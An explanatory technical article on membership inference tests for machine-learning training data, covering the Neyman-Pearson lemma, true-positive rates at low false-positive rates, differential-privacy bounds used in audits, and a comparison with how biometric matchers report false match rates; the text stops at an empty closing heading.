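# Confirming that a record was in a model's training data: the Neyman-Pearson test, low false-positive rates and the comparison with biometrics

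## What does an audit claim when it says a record was in the training data?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on a large set of examples, called the training data, measures its error on each, and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. Each example is a record, such as a labelled photograph, a patient's row in a hospital table or a news article. A membership test takes the finished model and a record and decides whether the record was in the training data. Researchers call this a membership inference attack because the method began in privacy research.

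*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of testing whether a record was in a dataset to a 2008 genetics paper. In that paper, Nils Homer and colleagues compared a person's known genotype with summary figures for a pool of DNA and could tell whether the pool included that person's sample. If the pool came from the patients in a medical study, being in it revealed a diagnosis. In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues did something similar with large neural networks, using only the models' answers.

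People now want such tests to serve as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, consider a writer or publisher who has to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on their work. Data protection authorities face the opposite claim when a company says its model no longer contains anyone's personal data. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), explains when data counts as anonymous. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that the Board applies the guidelines to AI models and asks for documented testing, but does not explain how to design a test or how far its result counts as evidence.

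### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It gives each possible label a probability, and the probability it gives the correct label is its confidence. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that confidence, which is about 0.01 when the confidence is 99% and 0.69 when it is 50%. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so members (records that were in it) tend to have lower losses than non-members. In 2018 Samuel Yeom and colleagues used this difference to build a simple membership test, which classes a record as a member if its loss is low enough. The quantity that a membership test compares with a cut-off is called the score, and the cut-off is called the threshold. By convention a high score points to membership, so here the score is the loss with its sign flipped.

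At any threshold, the test can wrongly flag a non-member, which is a false positive, or miss a member. Suppose a tester has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the test flags 50 of the members and one of the non-members. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags, is 5%. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags, is 0.1%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

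### The membership game

To count errors, somebody has to know the right answers. Researchers arrange this with a game. The version in general use comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a paper that went through a security conference in 2022 and shaped most of what followed. It runs like this:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some large source of records and trains a model on it.
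2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same source, making sure that it is not in the training set.
3. The tester receives the record, and may query the model and draw further records from the source.
4. The tester guesses which way the coin fell.

The tester is choosing between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the record was not in the training data. Repeating the game many times gives a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR).

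The game's setup favors the tester. Members and non-members come from the same source, so they differ only in membership. A fair coin decides membership, so half the records are members. The record is a random draw, so the two rates are averages over many records.

In a real dispute, even defining the null hypothesis takes some work. Zhang and colleagues suggest imagining that the developer had already collected the disputed record, then tossed a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate (FPR) is then the probability that the record's owner would falsely accuse the developer. This probability is taken over possible trainings of the model, with the record held fixed.

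### Three claims that audits run together

An auditor who reports a successful membership test may mean any of three things:

- that this record was in the training data of this model;
- that the test can identify some members with confidence;
- that the training method leaks at least a certain amount about the records it learns from.

The claim about the training method has the tidiest mathematics. Differential privacy is a guarantee, usually obtained by adding random noise, that limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Its main parameter is ε (smaller means stricter), with a small allowance δ. As *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out, if a training method has this guarantee, every membership test run against it must obey

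TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

An auditor can use the inequality to calculate a lower bound on ε from a test's TPR and FPR. If δ is negligible, the test above, with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, implies that e^ε is at least 50, so ε is at least 3.9. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, either the promise or the code is wrong. A real audit also allows for sampling error, so it yields a lower bound on leakage that holds with high probability. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses this form.

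The people running such an audit can know which records were members. Gaucher and colleagues report that Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea, who proposed this use of membership tests in 2020, found that some records are far easier to detect than others. The three concluded that an auditor should look at the most detectable record, and they worked out how to create such records. This makes sense for catching a method that leaks information about its training data, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an ordinary record that nobody planted was in that data.

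The claim about the test is also based on how well it sorts records whose membership is already known. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an "audit mode" in which the auditor holds the true membership labels and may use them to tune the test.

This section concerns the claim about the record, which is the hardest of the three because the record's status is in dispute. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model before release and finds no significant leakage across the training records. Later, one person withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The earlier test provides little evidence about that person's record, because it drew its statistical power from pooling many records. Finding no significant leakage on average does not rule out leakage of a single record. Similarly,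 showing that a test can identify some training records does not show that this record was one of them.

An auditor also has to define the record. Zhang and colleagues use the term for what may be a single text or a whole collection. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, study databases that spread one person's data over several linked tables, where a test of single rows underestimates the leakage about the person. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, distinguish the exact disputed text from a near-copy, such as the same news story on another site. A copyright owner may not much mind which of the two the developer used, but a claim that "this record" was in the training data is false if only the near-copy was.

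The claim is also one-sided. A flag may count as evidence of membership, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the record was absent. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a negative result does not prove that the developer left an example out. The test with a TPR of 5% misses 95 of every 100 members.

### Why average accuracy cannot support a claim about one record

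Until 2022, most papers judged membership tests by balanced accuracy, the share of right answers when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues criticized this measure by describing two imaginary tests that would get the same score. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses on everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person.

With 10,000 people, half of them members, the test with partial certainty gets 10 people right for sure and about 4,995 of the remaining 9,990 right by luck, for a total of about 5,005. The uniformly feeble test also gets 5,005 right. Their accuracy is the same, but only the first test gives any answers worth believing, which are those about its 10 people.

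The two come apart once the tester demands few false positives. Suppose that the partly certain test gives random scores to the people it guesses about, and that the feeble test can cut its false positives only by throwing away flags at random. The arithmetic then gives:

| FPR allowed | TPR, certain about 0.1% | TPR, right 50.05% on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001002% |
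| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1002% |

At an FPR of 0.001%, the partly certain test finds about a hundred times as many members as the feeble one. At 0.1% it finds only twice as many, because lucky guesses make up more of its correct results and the few people it can identify with certainty make up less. How low the FPR has to be therefore depends on how rare the identifiable members are. The AUC does not solve this problem, because it averages over every FPR, including those above 50%, where no accuser would want to operate. It puts the partly certain test barely above one half.

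The example from real data is now old, but it did a lot to change practice. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They took the ordinary precautions against overfitting, which is the tendency of a model to do much better on its training data than on new data, and the classifier reached 92% accuracy on images it had not seen. They then tested the loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues on the classifier. It achieved a balanced accuracy of about 60%, which looks like a modest success.

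At an FPR of 0.1%, the test found no members, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Its most confident predictions of membership were for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and 48% of these were correct, slightly worse than chance. It classified the 1% with the highest loss as non-members and was right every time.

A decent classifier gives easy images a low loss whether or not it trained on them. A very high loss is stronger evidence that an image was not in the training data, since training would have lowered it. The test was therefore good at ruling images out but useless for confirming that they had been used, which its 60% accuracy did not reveal. Carlini and colleagues responded with LiRA, which compares the model's behaviour on each record with the behaviour expected if that record were in the training data and if it were not.

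### What audits report now

They recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low end. By 2026 this had become normal practice. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, describe a consensus but object that the measure ignores how unlikely membership may have been before the test. Chen and colleagues call TPR at a low FPR the primary standard for audit mode. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it as a main result and the AUC as a supplement.

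Some papers still don't lead with the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). *AutoMIA* (2026) leads with the AUC and reports the TPR at a 5% FPR in an appendix. The threshold for "low" also varies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its own outputs, recommends 1%, and 0.1% or less where the sample is large enough. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, report at 1% and link low FPRs to membership claims that a tester could defend individually. Even 1% seems too high for an accusation about a single record, because the test would flag one in every hundred records that were not in the training data. At 5%, it would flag one in twenty.

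Some users would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer members. Chen and colleagues give the example of a copyright owner searching for every work that a developer may have used. They propose a separate measure for such users, the share of non-members a test correctly clears while missing almost no members. This measure suits a first search whose hits will be checked, but not an accusation that might follow, because false accusations of non-members have to be rare (*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, 2026).

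In 2022, Carlini and colleagues argued for the measure by pointing to computer security, where designers in many areas aim for low false-positive rates. They cited work on spam filters, malware, network intrusion and targeted phishing, and added that an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset. This is a good reason to score tests this way, and it bears on whether a test can identify some members with confidence. Their argument was not about how to prove a disputed case, and none of the work they cited for it concerns fingerprints or faces.

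Like a membership test, a biometric matcher produces a score, and its operators set a threshold to keep false matches below a chosen rate. The rate measured on pairs of fingerprints from different people is expected to hold for the next pair. An audit needs a separate argument to show that a false-positive rate measured on known non-members also applies to a disputed record.

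## What does the Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantee, and on what conditions?

A limit on the false-positive rate (FPR) caps the share of non-members a test may flag, but it doesn't determine which observations the test should flag. Many rules have the same FPR, and some find far more members than others. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) considered statistical tests in general and looked for the rule with the highest true-positive rate (TPR), or power, at a given FPR. Their result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, is that this rule flags the observations with the highest likelihood ratio. For a membership test, these are the observations that are most probable for a member relative to a non-member.

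The lemma's guarantee is about a procedure over many uses. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They wanted a "rule of behaviour" that would keep a person who followed it from being wrong too often in the long run. They did not say how rare false positives should be. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner, and left the balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty to the investigator.

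### The lemma and its proof

Suppose a tester can see only which of four bands a model's confidence on a record falls into, and knows how often each band occurs for non-members and for members:

| Band | Probability for a non-member | Probability for a member | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| B | 0.9% | 9% | 10 |
| C | 9% | 29% | 3.2 |
| D | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |

A tester who may flag 1% of non-members finds the most members by flagging bands A and B, which together contain 11% of the members. Flagging a random ninth of band C instead would flag the same share of non-members but find only 3.2% of the members.

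Most scores vary continuously, so the general version uses probability densities. A density is the height of a probability curve, and the probability of a narrow range of values is roughly the height times the width. Write x for the observation, p₀(x) for its density if the record is a non-member, and p₁(x) for its density if the record is a member. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x).

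The test flags the record whenever Λ(x) exceeds a threshold t, chosen so that Λ(x) exceeds t for a share α of non-members. According to the lemma, no other test that uses x and has an FPR of α or less can have a higher TPR. If several observations have a ratio of exactly t, the test may have to flag a random share of them to reach an FPR of α. In the table, an FPR of 0.5% means flagging all of band A and a random four ninths of band B, which gives a TPR of 6%.

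The proof takes a few lines. Let a(x) be 1 where the ratio test flags and 0 where it does not, and let b(x) be the probability that some rival test flags x. Where p₁(x) is greater than t × p₀(x), the ratio test flags, so a(x) is at least b(x). Where p₁(x) is smaller, the ratio test does not flag, so a(x) is at most b(x). Either way,

(a(x) − b(x)) × (p₁(x) − t × p₀(x)) ≥ 0.

Adding this up over all values of x gives

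TPR of ratio test − TPR of rival ≥ t × (FPR of ratio test − FPR of rival).

If the rival's FPR is no higher than the ratio test's, the right-hand side is zero or more, so the ratio test's TPR is at least as high as the rival's.

The likelihood ratio can give a better test than the one intuition suggests. Neyman and Pearson considered how to test, from five measurements, whether a bell curve with a known mean is wider than the null hypothesis allows. Many people would use the sample variance, which measures spread around the average of the five. The likelihood ratio test instead uses the spread around the known mean. At an FPR of 1%, if the true standard deviation is double the hypothetical one, the sample variance test misses the difference 49% of the time and the likelihood ratio test misses it about 42% of the time.

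### The slope of the ROC curve and the 1/t bound

The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio t at that threshold. Suppose the tester lowers the threshold slightly, so that the test also flags a thin slice of observations whose ratios are close to t. The FPR rises by the probability of that slice for non-members, and the TPR rises by its probability for members, which is t times as large. In the table, adding band B moves the test from an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 2% to an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 11%, which is a slope of 10.

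The ROC curve of a likelihood ratio test starts steep and flattens out, because lowering the threshold lowers the slope. If a tester applies a threshold to another score, the slope is still the ratio of that score's two densities at the threshold, but it may rise as well as fall along the curve.

The ratio also limits false positives directly. Wherever Λ(x) is at least t, p₀(x) is at most p₁(x)/t. Adding up over all such observations gives

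FPR ≤ TPR / t ≤ 1/t.

Under the null hypothesis, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the shape of the two densities. An accuser can therefore bound the FPR without calculating it exactly. The bound holds even if the tester has the wrong density for members, as long as that density integrates to 1 and the tester chose it before seeing the observation. Such a mistake can reduce true positives but can't push the FPR above the bound. The bound can fail if the density for non-members is wrong, because the tester then doesn't know how often a large ratio occurs by chance.

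### A worked example with two bell curves

Let non-member scores follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and member scores follow N(d,1), the same curve shifted right by d. The likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(dx − d²/2), which rises with x. Flagging high ratios is therefore the same as flagging high scores, so a threshold on the score is the best possible test.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a draw from N(0,1) is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. A threshold c gives an FPR of 1 − Φ(c) and a TPR of 1 − Φ(c − d). Eliminating c leaves

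TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d).

For an FPR of 0.1% the threshold is 3.09, and the formulas give:

| d | AUC | TPR at FPR 0.1% | Ratio at the threshold | TPR/FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.48% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 13 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 14% | 65 | 138 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 46% | 118 | 464 |

At this FPR, even the best test misses more than 98% of the members, even with an AUC of 0.76. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use the same pair of curves as a scale for privacy. They call a shift of 0.5 reasonably private, a shift of 1 borderline, and a shift of 3 basically non-private, because a tester can then keep both kinds of error at about 7%.

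The last two columns differ because one gives the likelihood ratio at the threshold and the other gives an average over all flagged scores. With d = 1, a score of exactly 3.09 is about 13 times as probable for a member as for a non-member. A score of 5 has a ratio of 90 but gets the same flag. TPR/FPR averages these ratios, weighted by how often each score occurs among non-members, and comes to about 18. On the ROC curve, 13 is the slope at the threshold, and 18 is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* describes a long-standing confusion between the two in the scientific literature.

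The likelihood ratio is 18 for someone who knows only that the test flagged the record. If the score is known to be 3.09, the ratio is 13, and quoting 18 would overstate the evidence. An auditor who has the score should therefore report the score's likelihood ratio as well as the flag.

The 1/t bound can be very loose here. For a ratio of 1,000, the bound is 0.1% of non-members. With d = 1, reaching that ratio requires a score of 7.4, which fewer than one non-member in ten trillion would get. With d = 3, about 0.007% of non-members reach the ratio.

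### The best test of what the tester observes

The lemma's guarantee covers only tests that use the same observation. If the tester discards information before the test, the guaranteed test is the best one possible with what remains. Suppose a coarser report merges bands A and B in the table above. At an FPR of 0.1%, a tester who can tell the two bands apart flags band A and finds 2% of members. A tester with the merged report can do no better than flag a random tenth of the combined band, which finds 1.1% of members.

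This matters for membership tests because they apply the lemma to only part of what could be observed. Carlini and colleagues explain that the ideal test would compare the probability of all the trained model's weights under training with the record and training without it. Nobody can calculate those probabilities, so they replace the model with a single number, its loss on the record, and compare the densities of that number in the two cases. Dong and colleagues prove that processing an observation can never make the two hypotheses easier to tell apart. A likelihood ratio test on the loss is therefore at best the strongest test that uses only the loss, and a test that uses the weights or more queries may be more powerful. A reversible change loses no information, so the tester can use either the loss or the confidence from which it is calculated.

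The word "optimal" can also mislead because the best test may still find very few members. At d = 0.5, it finds fewer than one member in 200 at an FPR of 0.1%, and no other test using the same score would find more at that FPR.

### When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities

The Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to a test between two simple hypotheses. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it completely specifies the probabilities of what the tester may observe. A hypothesis that leaves something open, such as the spread of a bell curve, is composite.

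The hypothesis "this record was not in the training data" is composite as stated. An absent record's score depends on the other records in the training data, how closely any of them resemble it, and how the developer trained the model. Each combination may give a different distribution of scores, and so a different false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Suppose, for example, that non-member scores follow N(m,1), where m can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on how much similar material the developer used, and member scores follow N(3,1). A tester who assumes that m = 0 sets the threshold at 3.09 and expects an FPR of 0.1%. If m is really 1, the FPR is 1.8%. To keep it at or below 0.1% for every possible m, the tester has to raise the threshold to 4.09, which lowers the TPR from 46% to 14%. If member scores followed N(1,1) instead, they would have the same distribution as non-member scores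 with m = 1, so no test could have a TPR above 0.1% while keeping the FPR at or below 0.1% for all m.

The membership game avoids the problem by specifying where the training data comes from and how the challenger trains the model. Averaging over all the training sets the challenger might have drawn gives a single distribution, which makes the null hypothesis simple. However, the FPR is then an average over those training sets. This approach also requires knowing the data source and the training method, which an outsider facing a deployed model usually doesn't know.

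Sometimes a test can be chosen so that its FPR does not depend on an unknown quantity. Neyman and Pearson gave the example of a bell curve with a known mean and an unknown spread. Student's test compares the sample's average with the sample's own spread, so its FPR is the same whatever the true spread. A membership tester would similarly need a score whose distribution for non-members does not depend on the unknown training set.

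The alternative hypothesis can be composite too, but this is often less of a problem. In the bell-curve example, the tester doesn't need to know d. A threshold of 3.09 gives an FPR of 0.1% and is the best test for every positive d, because the scores rank in the same order under all of these alternatives. If membership might either raise or lower the score, no single test is best, since one case needs a threshold on the high side and the other needs one on the low side. Neyman and Pearson also found no common best test when both the mean and the spread may change. They proposed a compromise and noted that the choice might have to reflect which alternatives were more probable beforehand.

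### When the tester has to estimate the densities

In practice the tester has to estimate p₀ and p₁, usually by training many shadow models with and without the record. The lemma's guarantee does not apply to a ratio of estimates. Errors in the estimates can change how the test ranks observations, which lowers the TPR, and can misplace the threshold, which changes the FPR.

An error in the estimated spread has a large effect at low FPRs. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of drawing all the shadow models' training sets from one fixed dataset. Because the training sets overlap, the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. If each training set is half of the dataset, and the choice of data is the only source of variation, the estimated variance is about half its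 true value. With d = 1, this raises the apparent AUC from 0.76 to 0.84. A tester using this estimate to set a threshold for a 0.1% FPR would choose 2.19 instead of 3.09, and would wrongly flag 1.4% of non-members on models trained on fresh data.

The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose that non-member scores have the right mean and variance but follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than a bell curve. The threshold that a bell curve gives for an FPR of 0.1% then has a true FPR of 0.63%. The threshold for 0.001% has a true FPR of 0.12%, about 120 times the nominal rate. A fit that looks good in the middle of the distribution may be badly wrong in the tail, where the threshold for an accusation lies.

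Unequal variances cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the tester knows both bell curves exactly, but member scores have a standard deviation of s instead of 1. The usual formula for a plain threshold, as in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, becomes

TPR = Φ((d + Φ⁻¹(FPR)) / s).

With d = 1 and s = 0.5, members cluster tightly around a score of 1, and scores above 3 come almost entirely from non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the plain threshold finds 0.0015% of members, which is much worse than flagging records at random. The likelihood ratio peaks at a score of 1.33 and falls on both sides. The best test therefore flags a narrow band around 1.33 and finds 0.39% of members, about 270 times as many as the plain threshold. This is still very few, because the ratio is never higher than 3.9.

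When members' scores are more spread out than non-members', a plain threshold finds only slightly fewer members than the best test. With d = 1 and s = 2, the plain threshold finds 14.8% of members, and the best test, which also flags extremely low scores, finds 15.4%. Jälkö and colleagues make the same point about optimality and add that the plain threshold still has the intended FPR, provided the tester has the right distribution for non-members.

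Statisticians who study medical imaging call an ROC curve "improper" if it dips below the line for random guessing. According to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*, a meaningful score should rise with the likelihood ratio, and such dips don't seem to occur in reliable medical data. They do occur in membership testing, where the simple loss threshold found no members of CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1% and so fell below the line for random guessing. Its score ranked images in a different order from the likelihood ratio of membership.

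### The ceiling from differential privacy

So far the best TPR has depended on two densities that the tester may not know. Differential privacy puts a limit on it without them. A training method has this guarantee if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set E of possible trained models,

probability of a model in E from one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability of a model in E from the other + δ.

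Let E be the set of models on which a membership test would flag the record. Training with the record produces such a model with a probability equal to the TPR, and training without it does so with a probability equal to the FPR. This proves the ceiling that auditors rely on:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved this for δ = 0. They allowed the tester to know the method and the population from which the data came, so secrecy about either plays no part in the bound. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended the result to any δ and proved the converse. A method has the guarantee if, and only if, every test on every such pair of datasets obeys the ceiling and a companion inequality for records that the test clears:

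1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test with an FPR of 0.1% can find at most about 0.27% of members. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies this reasoning to the 2020 US census and tabulates the upper bound on the TPR for values of ε from 0.1 to 4. At an FPR of 0.1%, the bound is 0.74% for ε = 2 and 5.5% for ε = 4. At ε = 8, the two inequalities together allow a TPR above 99.9%, so the guarantee barely limits the test.

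The ceiling covers every record, including a disputed one. When δ = 0, the guarantee also caps the likelihood ratio of any observation at e^ε, which is 2.7 for ε = 1. If a developer trained a model with that guarantee, no membership test could provide strong evidence that a particular record was in the training data, even if it was. The cap is looser for someone whose work appears more than once. If five records come from the same work, the guarantee for all five together has an ε of 5, and the ceiling at an FPR of 0.1% rises to about 15%.

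A single pair of numbers, ε and δ, is a crude description of what a tester can do. Dong and colleagues replace it with a curve. For two distributions P and Q, their trade-off function gives the lowest share of misses that any test can achieve at each FPR:

T(P,Q)(α) = lowest possible 1 − TPR among tests with FPR ≤ α.

The trade-off function is the best ROC curve turned upside down, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma the likelihood ratio test achieves it. A training method satisfies f-differential privacy if its trade-off function never falls below a stated curve f for any two datasets that differ in one record. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) also uses f as a limit on what an adversary can infer. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) notes that the protection holds at every FPR.

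If a program publishes a number after adding bell-shaped noise to it, the worst case for privacy is exactly the choice between two bell curves like those in the worked example, N(0,1) and N(d,1). Here d is the largest change that one record can make to the number, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Dong and colleagues also proved that when a method combines many steps, each of which leaks very little, its trade-off function approaches that of two bell curves. Private training is such a method, because it adds noise to each of a long series of small updates.

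The example also shows how the curve relates to ε and δ. With d = 1 the ROC curve passes through an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 1.8%, where its slope is 13.3. The tangent at that point is

TPR = 13.3 × FPR + 0.5%.

This is the differential-privacy ceiling with e^ε = 13.3 and δ = 0.5%. Each point on the curve has its own tangent, and so its own pair of ε and δ. A pair chosen for one FPR can give a loose limit on the TPR at another. For example, the same method satisfies the guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 12.7%, but at an FPR of 0.1% that pair only limits the TPR to 13%, about seven times its true maximum.

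### Measuring leakage with a membership test

Solving the inequality for ε gives the auditor's lower bound on leakage:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With δ = 0, the bell curves with d = 3 give a bound of 6.1 at an FPR of 0.1%. The bound depends on the threshold. With d = 1 it is 2.9 at an FPR of 0.1% and 4.0 at 0.001%, because the most extreme scores carry the highest ratios.

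Sampling error can greatly weaken the bound. The earlier test, which flagged 50 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members, gave a bound of 3.9. If the 2,000 trials are independent and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of error on each rate, the auditor has to use a TPR of about 3.9% and an FPR of about 0.47%, which lowers the bound to 2.1.

The companion inequality gives a second bound, from how well a test clears records:

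ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)).

A test that classifies 5% of non-members and only 0.1% of members as non-members also shows that ε is at least 3.9 when δ = 0. This lower bound is high, but the test may still be unable to confirm that any record was in the training data.

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training method, so the bound is too. The guarantee covers every possible dataset and every record in it, and its probabilities refer to repeated runs of the training program. A single pair of datasets that violates the inequality disproves the guarantee, so auditors can concentrate on the most detectable record. They can also pool many records, because if each record's TPR and FPR satisfy the bound, so do the averages. If the averages violate it, at least one record does too, but the averages do not identify which.

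Suppose an audit proves that a method has an ε of at least 3.9, and a publisher wants to use this against the developer. The model's loss on the publisher's article might still have the same distribution whether or not the article was in the training data. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 for every value of the loss, and a flag based on that loss would be no evidence that the developer had used the article.

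## How do biometric tests report accuracy at a fixed false-accept rate?

Fingerprint and face recognition systems also choose between two hypotheses by comparing a score with a threshold. When a person enrols, the system takes measurements from an image of their finger or face and stores them as a reference. Later it takes the same measurements from a new image, called the probe, and a program called a matcher scores how similar they are to the reference. The null hypothesis is that the probe and the reference come from different people.

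The score can be a likelihood ratio. *Biometric Verification Secure Against Malicious Adversaries* (Bassit, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes a matcher that treats each measurement as a draw from a bell curve. In this model, two images of the same person give correlated values, and images of different people give independent ones. Suppose the values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 for the same person. If both images give a value of 2, the likelihood ratio is about 15. If both give 0, it is only 2.3, because values near 0 are common and strangers often share them. If one image gives 2 and the other 0, the ratio is about 1 in 2,200. The matcher adds the logarithms of these ratios over all the measurements, which assumes that they are independent of each other.

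### Genuine and impostor comparisons

To measure errors, testers need comparisons whose right answer they know. A genuine comparison, also called mated, pairs two samples from the same person. An impostor comparison, also called non-mated, pairs samples from different people. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines two error rates:

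- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that the matcher declares a match.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it declares a non-match.

The "impostors" in such a test normally do not try to deceive the system. In a signature recognition test, for instance, they sign their own names rather than forging someone else's. The FMR therefore measures how often strangers resemble each other by chance, and a skilled forger may succeed far more often.

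Testers can make many impostor comparisons from stored samples. If 1,000 people each supply one reference and one probe, comparing each probe with the references of the other 999 people gives 999,000 comparisons. The standard accepts this method as efficient and unbiased, but warns that the comparisons are not statistically independent, since each person takes part in many of them.

### Error rates of a whole system

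In the standard, the FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons, while the false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) describe whole transactions, in which somebody claims an identity and the system accepts or rejects the claim. Despite this distinction, people often use "false accept rate" as another name for the FMR.

A transaction can fail before the matcher has anything to compare, for example because the image is too poor. The standard leaves these failures out of the FMR and FNMR but includes them in the FAR and FRR. If a share F of attempts fails in this way and each person has one attempt, then

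FRR = F + (1 − F) × FNMR,

FAR = (1 − F) × FMR.

With F at 2%, an FNMR of 3% and an FMR of 0.01%, the FRR is 4.9% and the FAR is 0.0098%.

Many systems also allow several attempts. If the system in this example allows three, and the attempts are independent, the FRR falls to 0.012% and the FAR rises to 0.029%. But real attempts are not independent, because someone with worn fingertips who fails once is likely to fail again. The standard therefore requires testers to measure the FAR and FRR on complete transactions instead of calculating them from single comparisons.

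The same distinction applies to an accuser who runs several membership tests on one record and reports whichever one flags it. With five tests, each with an FPR of 0.1%, the FPR of the whole procedure can be as high as 0.5%.

### Why the false match rate comes first

As in a membership test, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Under the standard, testers should therefore report both rates at the same threshold or show them on a detection error trade-off (DET) plot.

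Each point on a DET plot gives the two error rates at one threshold, with false positives on the horizontal axis and misses on the vertical axis. The plot contains the same information as an ROC curve but shows the miss rate instead of the hit rate, so a better matcher has a lower curve. Both axes are usually logarithmic, which makes it easier to distinguish matchers with miss rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, which would look almost the same on linear axes.

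To compare matchers by a single number, testers usually fix the FMR and report the FNMR at that rate. Bassit and colleagues give 1% and 0.1% as common choices for the FMR. Testers fix the FMR mainly because the two errors have different consequences. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explain that a user can often recover from a false non-match by trying again or logging in another way. A false match may let a stranger into the account.

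NIST's guidelines require a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 or better, but only recommend a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the previous FMR requirement was one in 1,000, and NIST tightened it because the technology had improved. The new limit applies to zero-effort impostors and must hold for every demographic group at one fixed threshold, since error rates can differ between groups.

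Even at an FMR of one in 10,000, NIST's guidelines allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds, partly because the FMR does not account for deliberate impersonation. They also limit consecutive failed attempts to five, or ten if the system checks for fakes such as photographs and masks. At one in 10,000, the maximum permitted FMR, an impostor would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting a match in five independent attempts, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance in ten.

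Which error is more harmful depends on what the person is claiming. Somebody applying for a first identity card may have to show that they are not already in the database under another name. In that case, a false non-match allows fraud, while a false match is an inconvenience (slides from the International Conference on Biometrics, 2012). Similarly, a low FPR in a membership test protects a developer against false accusations, but it does not protect a person whose data a company wrongly declares absent from its model.

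### Verification and identification

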